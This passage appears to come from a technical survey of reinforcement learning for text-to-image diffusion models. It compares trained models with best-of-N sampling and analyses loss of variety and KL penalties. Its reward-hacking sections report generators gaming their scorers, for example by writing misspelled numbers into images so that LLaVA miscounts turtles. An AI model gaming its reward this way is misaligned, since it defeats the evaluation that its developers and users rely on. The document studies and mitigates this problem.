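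Attribute binding falls between the two patterns. Eight pictures from the base model succeed as often as one from the trained model, as in sharpening, but pass@32 also rose from 0.90 to 0.98. The trained model solved nine of the ten prompts that the base model had failed, though its average success rate on the ten was only 24%. Under GenEval's official scoring rule, attribute binding counts as sharpened, because the base model had failed six of the ten prompts only by drawing an extra object, which that rule allows. The other five labels are the same under either rule.

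Text rendering also shows a mixture of new ability and greater reliability. Zhang and Liu tested the Flow-GRPO model trained with a text reader on 200 prompts and required every letter to be right. Training raised the success rate from 0.19 to 0.64 with one picture per prompt, and from 0.79 to 0.97 with 32. The gain with 32 pictures was 0.11 for texts of up to 13 characters and 0.26 for texts of 17 or more, on which the base model had failed most often.

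The position category, which accounts for 35% of the total improvement, raises the overall average to 31 base pictures per trained picture. That average is not typical of any of the six categories. Choosing the best of eight base pictures with GenEval's own detector recovers 90% of the gain from training for the other five categories combined, but 41% for position.

### Why one training run might do both

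GRPO learns from differences between pictures of the same prompt. If each picture has a probability $p$ of being correct, the probability that a group of $G$ pictures contains no correct one is

$$(1-p)^G.$$

Flow-GRPO generates images in groups of 24 per prompt. The base model's average success rate on position prompts is 16%, and at that rate only 1.5% of groups would contain no correct image. At a success rate of 1%, 79% of groups would contain none. The model therefore learns little about layout from prompts on which it very rarely succeeds, because most of those groups have no example of the right arrangement.

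Zhang and Liu propose that the missing signal comes from other prompts, since all prompts share the same network weights. Suppose the model usually ignores the words "left of". An update that makes it put a dog left of a bench may then also help it put a cup left of an umbrella. To a first approximation, one training step on prompt $c$ changes the log-probability of a denoising path $\tau'$ for another prompt $c'$ by

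$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau' \mid c') \cdot \nabla_\theta J(c),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $J(c)$ is the average reward for the first prompt. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and a correct picture for the second prompt becomes more likely even if the model has never drawn one.

On this account, training unlocks an ability only when many prompts fail for the same reason, the base model succeeds on some of them, and enough of them appear in training. Position prompts fit well because the base model succeeds on some of them and they made up 41% of the training prompts. The purple bear prompt doesn't fit because it fails over how the model interprets one phrase. Success on other prompts doesn't affect that interpretation, and the KL penalty discourages changes to it. A version trained without the penalty does draw the bear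 as an animal.

The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients for different position prompts point in the same direction. In the public model, the amount of training and the room for improvement also vary together. Counting prompts made up 29% of training, so counting might also have shown unlocking if GenEval had included counts that the base model never gets right.

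### Practised objects improve first

Zhang and Liu trained their own versions of the model to see the order in which the changes appear. They trained on prompts with 60 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object and kept the other 20 for testing. They had only one graphics processor, so they used groups of eight pictures and far less training than Flow-GRPO's developers.

The first run covered all prompt types and used 14,000 pictures. On official prompts outside its training set, the success rate with one picture rose from 0.51 to 0.56, while the chance of at least one success in 32 pictures hardly changed, from 0.91 to 0.92. For every prompt type, the base model was at least as likely to succeed within two pictures as the trained model was with one.

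The second run trained only on position prompts. The table compares test prompts whose two objects both appeared in training with test prompts whose two objects were both new. "Hard prompts" are those the base model failed in all 32 tries. There are 13 hard prompts in the first group and 17 in the second.

| Training pictures | Practised objects, all prompts | New objects, all prompts | Practised objects, hard prompts | New objects, hard prompts |
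|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Over the first 26,000 pictures, the model became slightly more reliable with both groups of objects but still failed nearly all the hard prompts. After that, it began to solve hard prompts, and it did so much sooner when it had practised placing both objects. One new object was enough to cause most of the delay. On hard prompts with one practised and one new object, the success rate was 0.12 after 95,000 pictures.

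Training on the exact prompt gave no advantage. Of the 59 test prompts with two practised objects, 50 had appeared in training and nine had not, and both sets scored 0.53 after 78,000 pictures. So the model was not memorizing layouts for particular prompts, but it also hadn't learned a general rule for "left of" that works immediately for any pair of objects.

The last 17,000 pictures brought no clear improvement in any group, and Zhang and Liu don't know why. This plateau is unlikely to be permanent. Flow-GRPO's usual training gets through 95,000 pictures in about 80 rounds and continues for thousands of steps. When its developers also left 20 kinds of object out of training, success on position prompts with unseen objects reached 0.84. The delay for new objects may therefore be mostly a feature of early training. Zhang and Liu did only one run, with 13 to 17 hard prompts per group, so the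 exact figures could easily change in a repeat.

### Sixteen pictures against one, judged by people

In all these tests, the detector that supplied the training reward was also used to score the pictures. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, used human judges to test the same base and trained models on 398 new prompts. Of these, 258 combined familiar objects in harder ways, such as "three books and four bottles", and 140 included objects that GenEval's detector can't recognize, as in "a crown right of a sunflower".

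It also replaced the selection assumed by pass@k with one that a user could carry out. pass@k assumes that a correct picture will always be chosen if there is one, but in practice a program has to choose without knowing which pictures are correct. Here, the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B made the choice by scoring each picture with VQAScore's method.

Bhatnagar specified the main test in a time-stamped plan before generating any test pictures. For each prompt, the test would compare a single picture from the trained model with the one the picker chose from 16 base-model pictures. A picture would count as correct only if two automatic judges, a vision-language model and an object detector, both passed it. The trained model's picture was correct for 68.0% of prompts and the picked base-model picture for 58.8%, a gap of 9.3 points, calculated before rounding (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8).

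The two automatic judges gave different results for the gap when used alone, so three people labelled pictures without knowing the study's hypotheses or which model had made each picture. The table shows the share of correct base pictures minus the share of correct trained pictures, in percentage points, so a negative number means the trained model did better.

| Who picked the base picture | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
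|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, from 16 (first check) | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, from 16 (second check) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, from 16 (second check) | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges, from 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

People saw a smaller overall gap than the automatic judges did. The trained model is far ahead on position prompts no matter who picks the base picture, but on other prompts the picked base picture is as good or better. Bhatnagar noticed this split in the first check and specified it in advance for the second, which used a new random draw. However, the rows are not independent, because they share prompts and stored sets of pictures, and nearly all the labels come from the same two people.

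The figures for all prompts depend mostly on the mix of prompt types. About a fifth of these prompts specify a position, close to the share in GenEval. On a test set with no position prompts, best-of-16 would look at least as good as training.

When people judged the pictures, three from the base model did about as well as one from the trained model on prompts that didn't specify a position. At least one of the three was correct for 76.2% of these prompts, and the single picture from the trained model was correct for 75.9%. On prompts that did specify a position, people found a correct picture among eight from the base model for only 51.9% of prompts, compared with 92.4% for one picture from the trained model. One person judged all the base model's pictures for a prompt in a row, which may have made that model look slightly better than it is, but this could hardly explain a gap of 40 points.

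The automatic judges rated at least one of 16 pictures correct for 75.6% of all prompts, but InternVL3.5-8B chose a correct one for only 58.8%. The reason for failure also differed by prompt type: when the prompt didn't specify a position, there was usually a correct picture that InternVL3.5-8B often missed, whereas when it did, there was often no correct picture to choose. Using InternVL3.5-8B to choose from 16 of the trained model's pictures also raised that model's success rate from 68.0% to 77.8%.

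Training did worse than picking from the base model's pictures when the prompt specified numbers for two kinds of object. People judged the picked picture correct 36.7% of the time and the trained model's picture correct 18.3% of the time. Flow-GRPO's counting prompts name only one kind of object, which may be why training helped so little here.

Bhatnagar repeated the main test with FLUX.1-dev and a version of it trained on GenEval's rules. Best-of-16 sampling from the base model scored 8.1 points below a single picture from the trained version. The gap was 29.1 points on position prompts and 2.9 on the others. No person checked those pictures. The test has now covered two base models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but both are flow-matching models trained on much the same prompts.

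### Which is cheaper?

A trained model takes no longer to draw a picture than its base model, about 1.75 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Drawing 16 pictures and picking one takes 28.7 seconds, so each prompt served by training instead of best-of-16 saves about 27 seconds. Training that takes $H$ processor-hours therefore pays for itself after

$$M = \frac{3600\,H}{28.7 - 1.75}$$

prompts. For 1,000 hours, $M$ is about 134,000. According to the owner of the Flow-GRPO code, its GenEval model took around 2,000 hours, which doubles the figure to 267,000. Bhatnagar also estimates a break-even point of 36,000 prompts for a newer method that reaches a similar GenEval score with much less training.

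These figures treat best-of-16 as a substitute for training, but it isn't one on position prompts. For prompts without positions, the comparison may overstate the benefit of training, since a person needed only about three base pictures. A program can also pick well when the prompt asks for text, because it can read the text in each picture and compare it with the requested words. With a program picking this way, the base model needed about six tries to match one picture from the text-trained model, as judged by a vision-language model.

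### Prompts that the base model almost never solves

Bhatnagar then counted the prompts that only one of the two models solved within 128 tries. The trained model alone solved 20 and the base model alone solved three. After the labellers agreed on stricter rules for ambiguous colours and counts, the numbers were 20 and five.

The base model then got 1,024 tries at each of the first 20 prompts and solved ten, though its successes on those ten were extremely rare. Eight of the ten unsolved prompts combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". People checked only the base model's pictures that the automatic judges had passed, so it may have solved a few more.

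There is also a mathematical benchmark for what pure reweighting of the base model's pictures would look like. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct picture and 0 for a wrong one, and training finds the ideal balance between the reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The trained model then draws each picture $x$ with a probability proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If $q$ is the base model's success rate on a prompt and $p$ is the trained model's, it follows that

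$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The odds of success grow by the same factor on every prompt. If that factor were six, a 50% success rate would rise to 86%, a 10% rate to 40%, and a 1% rate to only 6%.

The average factor in Bhatnagar's data was six, but the factor varied widely between prompts, and chance could not explain 69% of the variation. The increase tended to be larger where the base model was weaker. A uniform factor of six would have given the trained model a success rate of 61.5%, less than the actual 68.0%. Training thus helped hard prompts more than simple reweighting predicts. This fits the idea that training on one prompt improves results on others, but doesn't test it directly. Real training also differs from the formula in that it gives partial credit, applies the penalty at each denoising step, and stops before reaching the ideal balance.

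Another experiment switched between the trained model and the base model partway through each picture, using 33 prompts where training had helped a lot. When the trained model took the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model took the other 32, 89% of the improvement remained. With the order reversed, only 30% remained. On these prompts, training mostly changed how the model lays out a picture at the start, and the base model could finish the picture almost as well once the layout was in place.

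### When both models draw many pictures

People can also use best-of-N with a trained model, and this can change which model is better. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) gave both models up to 128 tries on each of the 800 prompts in GenEval 2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered questions about each object, attribute, number and relation in a prompt. Each picture's score was the geometric mean of the probabilities Qwen3-VL-8B gave to the right answers. The table shows the average score of the best picture for each prompt. QUPO is a training method that Wang and Ying propose.

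| Pictures drawn | Base model | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

With one picture, Flow-GRPO is clearly ahead of the base model, but the base model catches up by 32 pictures and leads at 128. Three other training methods, including DiffusionNFT, show the same reversal, as does BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images.

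The reversal happens because the best of many pictures depends on a model's rare successes. Let $Q(u)$ be the score below which a fraction $u$ of a model's pictures fall, and $\Delta Q(u)$ the trained model's $Q(u)$ minus the base model's, averaged over prompts. The trained model's lead with $N$ pictures is

$$A_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

With $N = 1$, all pictures count equally, but with $N = 128$, the best 1% get 72% of the weight. A model whose typical pictures improve while its best ones get worse will therefore win at small $N$ and lose at large $N$. This happened mainly on complex prompts. For GenEval 2 prompts with nine or ten elements, training hardly changed the score at $N = 1$, and all four trained models were behind at $N = 128$.

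The results depend heavily on the picker. In the main experiment, Wang and Ying selected the best picture with the same score they reported, so the picker always found the highest-scoring picture. No user has such a perfect picker. If Qwen3-VL fails to detect a particular error, 128 tries also give a model more chances to produce a picture with that error, which then counts as a success. With a separate, practical picker, Bhatnagar found that even choosing from 32 pictures by the base model reached only 60.3%, below the 68.0% for a single picture by the trained model.

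Wang and Ying repeated their test with one vision-language model picking the pictures and another judging them, and the base model still overtook Flow-GRPO. The reversal is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one scoring model. But the two models may miss the same errors, as Bhatnagar's human labels suggest such pairs do, and no person checked the GenEval 2 pictures.

A perfect picker alone does not produce the reversal. When Bhatnagar gave both models a perfect picker, the trained model's lead shrank from 26.8 points with one picture to 11.8 with 32, but the base model never got ahead. On the 156 hardest prompts, the trained model still led by 14.1 points with 128 pictures. Those prompts follow the wording of GenEval's templates, which Flow-GRPO was trained on, while GenEval 2's prompts can be much longer. Most likely, training adds new successes on prompts similar to the training prompts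 and loses some rare successes on prompts less like them. Differences in scoring could also contribute, since Bhatnagar counted only fully correct pictures and GenEval 2's score gives partial credit.

The loss seems avoidable. Ordinary training raises the expected reward of a single picture, whereas QUPO (quantile utility policy optimization) raises a weighted sum of the expected best rewards in groups of 1 to 16 pictures. For a group size of $k$, a picture's advantage is the average best reward of groups that include it minus that of groups that leave it out. For example, the four pictures with 4, 3, 5 and 2 giraffes have rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. With $k = 1$, their advantages are +0.33, 0, 0 and −0.33. With $k = 2$, they are +0.25 for the correct picture and −0.08 for each of the others. The pictures that are off by one giraffe then get no more credit than the one that is off by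 two, so training concentrates on the pictures that a picker would keep.

With the same amount of training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, QUPO scored higher than the base model up to 128 pictures, where the difference was only 0.015. On BAGEL, the best of 64 pictures scored 0.028 lower than the base model's after ordinary training, but matched it after QUPO. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with QUPO scored 0.88 on GenEval, lower than the public Flow-GRPO model's 0.95. However, the Flow-GRPO model had scored worse than the base model on GenEval 2 with 128 tries.

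## How do models earn reward without making better images?

A generator can raise its reward without meeting the prompt's requirements if it produces pictures that the scoring program scores too highly. This happened in an early experiment with DDPO, when Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that asked for a specific number of animals. The reward depended on how LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture. The generator began to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. In one published example, the letters "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

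In a typographic attack, writing in a picture misleads a vision-language model about what the picture shows. Reinforcement learning can produce one without any planning by the generator. Stable Diffusion sometimes draws marks that look like letters. If LLaVA's descriptions mention six turtles slightly more often when the marks resemble those words, the policy gradient makes such marks more likely. The words can be misspelled as long as LLaVA still recognizes them. Black and colleagues give the turtles as an example but do not report how often this happened.

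Under Flow-GRPO's counting formula, an image with eight turtles instead of six would get a reward of $1 - 2/6$, or about 0.67. A detector that counts turtles doesn't check anything outside its rules, such as the writing or whether the turtles have the right number of legs.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, adopt a formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average true reward $R$ of the pictures that model $\pi$ draws, and let $\tilde{R}$ be the reward used in training. Then $\tilde{R}$ is open to hacking if

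$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \tilde{R}).$$

A model can get the highest possible training reward and still do worse than the base model at what people wanted. Whether an image counts as reward hacking depends on what the true reward is. If the true reward is for the right number of turtles, a caption written in the image is hacking, but six badly drawn turtles are not. If it is for a picture that someone would want to use, both are hacking.

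### Saturated colours and duplicated limbs

To test how the choice of reward affects the images, Hong and colleagues trained separate copies of Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, on the preference model HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the finetuned judge ORM, and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Their main experiments used the one-billion-parameter version and ran for about 3,000 steps on T2I-R1's training prompts. During training, they also tracked scores that were not part of the reward.

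Training with HPS as the reward led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. The HPS and aesthetic scores rose at first, while the scores for matching the prompt fell. After about 1,200 steps, the measurements began to collapse. Training with Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which are easy to recognize but less varied and less realistic. With these two rewards, the aesthetic and human preference scores fell. DeQA, a vision-language model's rating of image quality that is sensitive to distortion and damaged texture, also fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise steadily under any of the rewards.

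The combination produced smaller but steadier gains, and the colours were still oversaturated. All four models also made structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Because of these defects, Hong's group tested the rewards on 202 pairs of a clean and a defective picture. Existing rewards scored the clean picture higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting a tie as half. Two measures of image quality did worst. A widely used aesthetic predictor got 42%, and MANIQA, which Yuan's group had included in AR-GRPO's reward, got 39%. With 202 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce results this far below 50%, so training on either measure could make defects more common.

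Grounding DINO usually gave both pictures the same score, but in the 59 pairs where the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher 46 times. A detector reward therefore seldom favors defects, but it usually doesn't penalize them either, so they can appear alongside changes that raise the reward.

### A reward that looks for defects

To fill this gap, Hong and colleagues made ArtifactReward, which asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic defects. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

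$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The researchers used about 200 labelled pictures to search for a better question to ask Qwen, without training the model's weights. They began with a short question about artifacts. In each round, a language model proposed new wordings based on pictures that Qwen had misclassified with the current question, and the program kept the wordings that best predicted the labels. An optimized version includes instructions for Qwen to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

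ArtifactReward chose the clean picture in 80% of the test pairs. Its accuracy may be lower on other pictures, since the examples used to develop the question were of the same kind as the test pairs.

Hong's group then added it to each training reward. The table shows how GPT-4o rated the realism of images from two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, the benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge.

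| Training reward | 1B, reward alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, reward alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| T2I-R1's rewards | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. Even without it, every reward made the smaller model's pictures more realistic than before training, despite the defects, which complicates the claim that ordinary rewards spoil the pictures. The clearest case of reward hacking is the larger model trained on HPS. Its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and its match to the prompt from 0.43 to 0.42, while its aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65.

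ArtifactReward has a much smaller effect on prompt following. With Grounding DINO as the main reward, adding ArtifactReward raised the prompt-matching rating from 0.29 to 0.32 in the smaller model and by less than 0.01 in the larger one. This rating does not measure counts or positions separately, so it is unclear whether removing defects helps with either.

ArtifactReward has two main drawbacks. It requires running a seven-billion-parameter model on every training picture, and it usually makes the pictures less striking. With HPS and Grounding DINO, the larger model's aesthetic rating fell from 0.68 to 0.59, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. Longer training could also exploit ArtifactReward's mistakes, since it rates the defective picture higher in about a fifth of the pairs.

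### Two models with the same GenEval score

A model can score high on GenEval despite a large loss of image quality. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's rules, one with the KL penalty that keeps a model close to its base and one without it. Both scored 0.95 on GenEval. The researchers measured the other scores in the table on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts not based on GenEval's templates.

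| Score | Base model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

Without the penalty, every quality and preference score fell below the base model's, so the damage extends to prompts unlike those in training. With the penalty, DeQA hardly changed and all three preference scores rose. This is good evidence that the penalty protects texture and overall appearance, but weaker evidence that it prevents bent rackets and extra limbs, because DeQA scored the clean picture higher in only 51% of the pairs in Hong's test.

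The pattern was similar but milder when the reward came from a text reader. Without the penalty, the text score was 0.93 instead of 0.92, and DeQA was 3.66 instead of 4.06.

Zhang and Liu compared the two GenEval-trained models prompt by prompt, with 32 pictures for each. The average success rates were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.92, but the rates differed by more than 0.1 on 117 of the 553 prompts. The table shows the number of successes for some of the most affected prompts.

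| Prompt | Base model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a tie right of a baseball bat | 0 | 30 | 3 |

Without the penalty, the model draws the purple bear as an animal instead of a toy and passes every time. For "a brown orange", it draws a dried slice of the fruit. These successes are not obviously cheating, because a purple animal is a reasonable answer to the prompt and perhaps a better one than a toy.

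Training without the penalty makes the rest of the picture less varied. Every image has the same pale background, and different starting noises lead to nearly identical compositions. Ten prompts scored more than 0.1 lower than before training, compared with one prompt when the penalty was on. For "a cow and a horse", the pictures converged on a single composition that usually fails the check. These declines are hard to see in GenEval's average because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

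### Losing variety

Pictures can become more alike even when each one is good. When Liu and colleagues trained with PickScore as the reward, leaving out the KL penalty barely changed the quality scores, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noises gave almost the same result. A person who asks for several versions of a picture then gets near-copies, and generating many pictures to pick the best becomes less useful.

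When GenEval's rules were the reward, images for the same prompt became less varied even with the penalty. Zhang and Liu generated eight images for each of 200 prompts and used DINOv2, an image-recognition network, to turn each image into a vector. The average distance between vectors for the same prompt fell from 0.36 before training to 0.24 after. The drop was largest for position prompts, from 0.39 to 0.22. The trained model usually places the two objects apart on a plain background, in nearly the same arrangement each time.

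Some loss of variety is desirable, because pictures can be wrong in many ways and a better model makes fewer wrong ones. Zhang and Liu therefore repeated the measurement with only correct pictures, on the 127 prompts for which both models had at least three. The distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so having fewer wrong pictures explains little of the change.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain the loss with a model from evolutionary biology. Suppose the pictures for a prompt fall into several kinds, such as different compositions. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the pictures and has an average reward $\bar{r}_k$, its share changes at the rate

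$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\left(\bar{r}_k - \sum_j w_j \bar{r}_j\right).$$

During training, kinds of images that score above the average become more common, and the rest become rarer. Suppose that for the prompt "a photo of four giraffes", images of giraffes standing in a row earn an average reward of 0.95, while images of giraffes around a waterhole, where they partly hide each other, earn 0.85. The ratio of row images to waterhole images grows exponentially until almost every image shows a row.

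A KL penalty stops this process before one kind takes over completely. When reward and penalty are optimally balanced, the ratio of rows to waterholes is the base model's ratio multiplied by $e^{(0.95-0.85)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 7.4. If the base model drew equally many of each, 88% of the trained model's pictures would show rows, so a moderate penalty still allows a considerable loss of variety.

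Fully correct pictures became more alike even though GenEval's rules give them all the same reward, so differences in reward cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and Liu suggest that the network's smoothness contributes. When training makes one successful path more likely, it also changes the predicted velocities nearby, so other starting noises begin to lead to the same picture.

### How much does a KL penalty cost?

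The penalty's main drawback is slower learning. Liu and colleagues reached the same GenEval score with it as without it, but training took longer, and reward hacking still occurred on some prompts. The penalty also requires running the base model at each training step to measure how far the new model has moved from it.

Black and colleagues stopped training by hand instead of using a KL penalty, and cited research on language models suggesting that the penalty may be no better than stopping early. Liu's learning curves contradict this for image generators. The model trained with the penalty reached the same final reward as the one without it and kept its image quality. Stopping early to preserve image quality would have meant giving up some of the reward.

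He and colleagues measured the harm to counting by training models on prompts for one to nine objects, then testing them on prompts for ten and eleven. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with each method.

| Training | Practised numbers | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
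| No KL penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty prevented most of the improvement. The model trained with the weaker penalty did almost as well as the one trained without a penalty on ten and eleven objects, but much worse on the numbers of objects used in training. The penalized models might have caught up with more training steps, as they did in Liu's GenEval experiment.

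### Combining several rewards

Another remedy is to combine rewards with different weaknesses, so that an image has to satisfy all of them. When Hong's larger model was trained on HPS and Grounding DINO together, it scored 0.48 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.42 for HPS alone and 0.44 for Grounding DINO alone, and its images were also more realistic than with either one. But combining rewards cannot correct a weakness they all share. Neither HPS nor Grounding DINO reliably penalizes defects, and the model trained on both still produced them.

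Combining rewards also divides the training effort among them. He et al. trained a model without a KL penalty on a reward that was 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, and it learned to draw text much more slowly than a model trained with GARDO. Developers must also choose the weights, and each additional reward model has to score every picture.

### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

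GARDO applies the KL penalty to about a tenth of the pictures, those whose reward looks too good to be true. It compares the training reward with two other scores, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each score, it computes the share of the other pictures in the batch that a picture beats. Suppose a picture beats 90% of the others on text accuracy but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score is

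$$0.90 - \frac{0.20 + 0.30}{2} = 0.65.$$

Training penalizes only the pictures with the highest suspicion scores, leaving the model free to increase reward on the others. The two extra scores only determine which pictures to penalize, so the model is not trained to raise those scores.

GARDO also resets the reference model to the current model when the distance between them passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps. An ordinary KL penalty always measures distance from the base model, so the penalty grows as the model improves. With resets, the penalty limits how quickly the model changes, but in principle many small changes could still take it far from the base model.

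GARDO's third component rewards variety among good pictures. For each picture, it uses DINOv3 vectors to find the most similar one in the group. If the picture's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by the distance between the two vectors. If two correct pictures have the same positive advantage but distances of 0.1 and 0.4, the more unusual one ends up with four times the advantage. Negative advantages stay the same, so an unusual failure gets no bonus.

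He et al. also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Preference scores within a group are often almost equal. If two pictures score 0.290 and 0.291, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, and the model trains on what may be noise in the reward.

The table compares these methods after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval's rules. HPSv3 is a preference score not used in training. Variety is the average distance between pictures for the same prompt, multiplied by 100.

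| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| No KL penalty, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety component | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Dropping the division helped only slightly. The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 score and preserved variety, but GenEval reached only 0.81. Full GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and recovered most of the lost preference score, reaching 9.27 compared with the base model's 9.70. He et al. describe GARDO as mitigating hacking without sacrificing efficiency, which fits these results better than the phrase "without reward hacking" in their title.

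GARDO's reported rise in variety above the base model's level may partly reflect differences that affect DINOv3 vectors more than they matter to people. GARDO rewards distance between these vectors during training, and the measure of variety also uses distances between them.

GARDO needs additional models to score and compare the training pictures. He et al. consider the added computation negligible for the small scorers they chose, but they say the method's main limitation is that it depends on such models. How well GARDO works also depends on which scorers it uses. In Hong's test, the aesthetic predictor scored the defective picture higher than the clean one more often than the reverse, so it is unreliable for detecting extra limbs. GARDO's checks probably work better against noise and blur than against broken shapes.

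Scores that weren't used as the reward fell slightly further with longer training. GARDO's text accuracy, which was the reward, rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400. Over the same period, its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and its GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60.

### Rewarding unusual pictures

DiverseGRPO gives rare kinds of picture a bonus. It measures how similar the pictures for a prompt look using DreamSim, a network designed to match human judgments of similarity, and sorts them into clusters. If a cluster contains $n_k$ of the $N$ pictures, each picture in it receives a bonus proportional to

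$$\sqrt{N/n_k}.$$

With 24 pictures, each picture in a cluster of 20 gets a bonus of 1.10, and each in a cluster of 4 gets 2.45. The program multiplies the bonus by 0.7 and adds the result to the ordinary reward before computing advantages.

When Liu, Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev on preference rewards, DiverseGRPO scored 14% to 19% higher than Flow-GRPO on DreamSim, a measure of variety, with equal or slightly better quality scores. But they ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, because the penalty slows the improvement in quality. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether DiverseGRPO preserves variety better than the usual KL penalty does. DiverseGRPO's training bonus is also calculated with DreamSim, although other measures of variety improved too.

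The bonus could weaken adherence to prompt constraints because wrong pictures receive it too. Suppose 23 pictures show the requested four giraffes in similar compositions and one unusual picture shows three. If the unusual picture forms its own cluster, its bonus is $0.7 \times 4.90$, or 3.43, while the others get 0.72. The difference far outweighs the 0.25 it loses for the missing giraffe. A developer who wants to train on counts would need a much smaller bonus or a rule like GARDO's, which gives extra credit only to pictures with a positive advantage.

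Other methods target particular kinds of sameness. The survey by Liu, He and Li describes DisCo, which compares the faces within a picture and penalizes those that look too similar, so that a prompt for five people does not produce five copies of one person. It also describes D²-Align, which comes with a benchmark that measures how far models have collapsed onto the styles a preference model scores highly. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) addresses the same loss of diversity. The Dirac delta in its title is a distribution with all its probability at one point, the extreme case in which every starting noise gives the same picture.

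DiverseGRPO also changes when the model has to stay close to its base. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated pictures that shared the first part of their denoising path and then separated, and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is weakest in those steps because it divides each change by the large amount of noise added there. DiverseGRPO removes this division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps. In the paper's tests, this helped even without the bonus.

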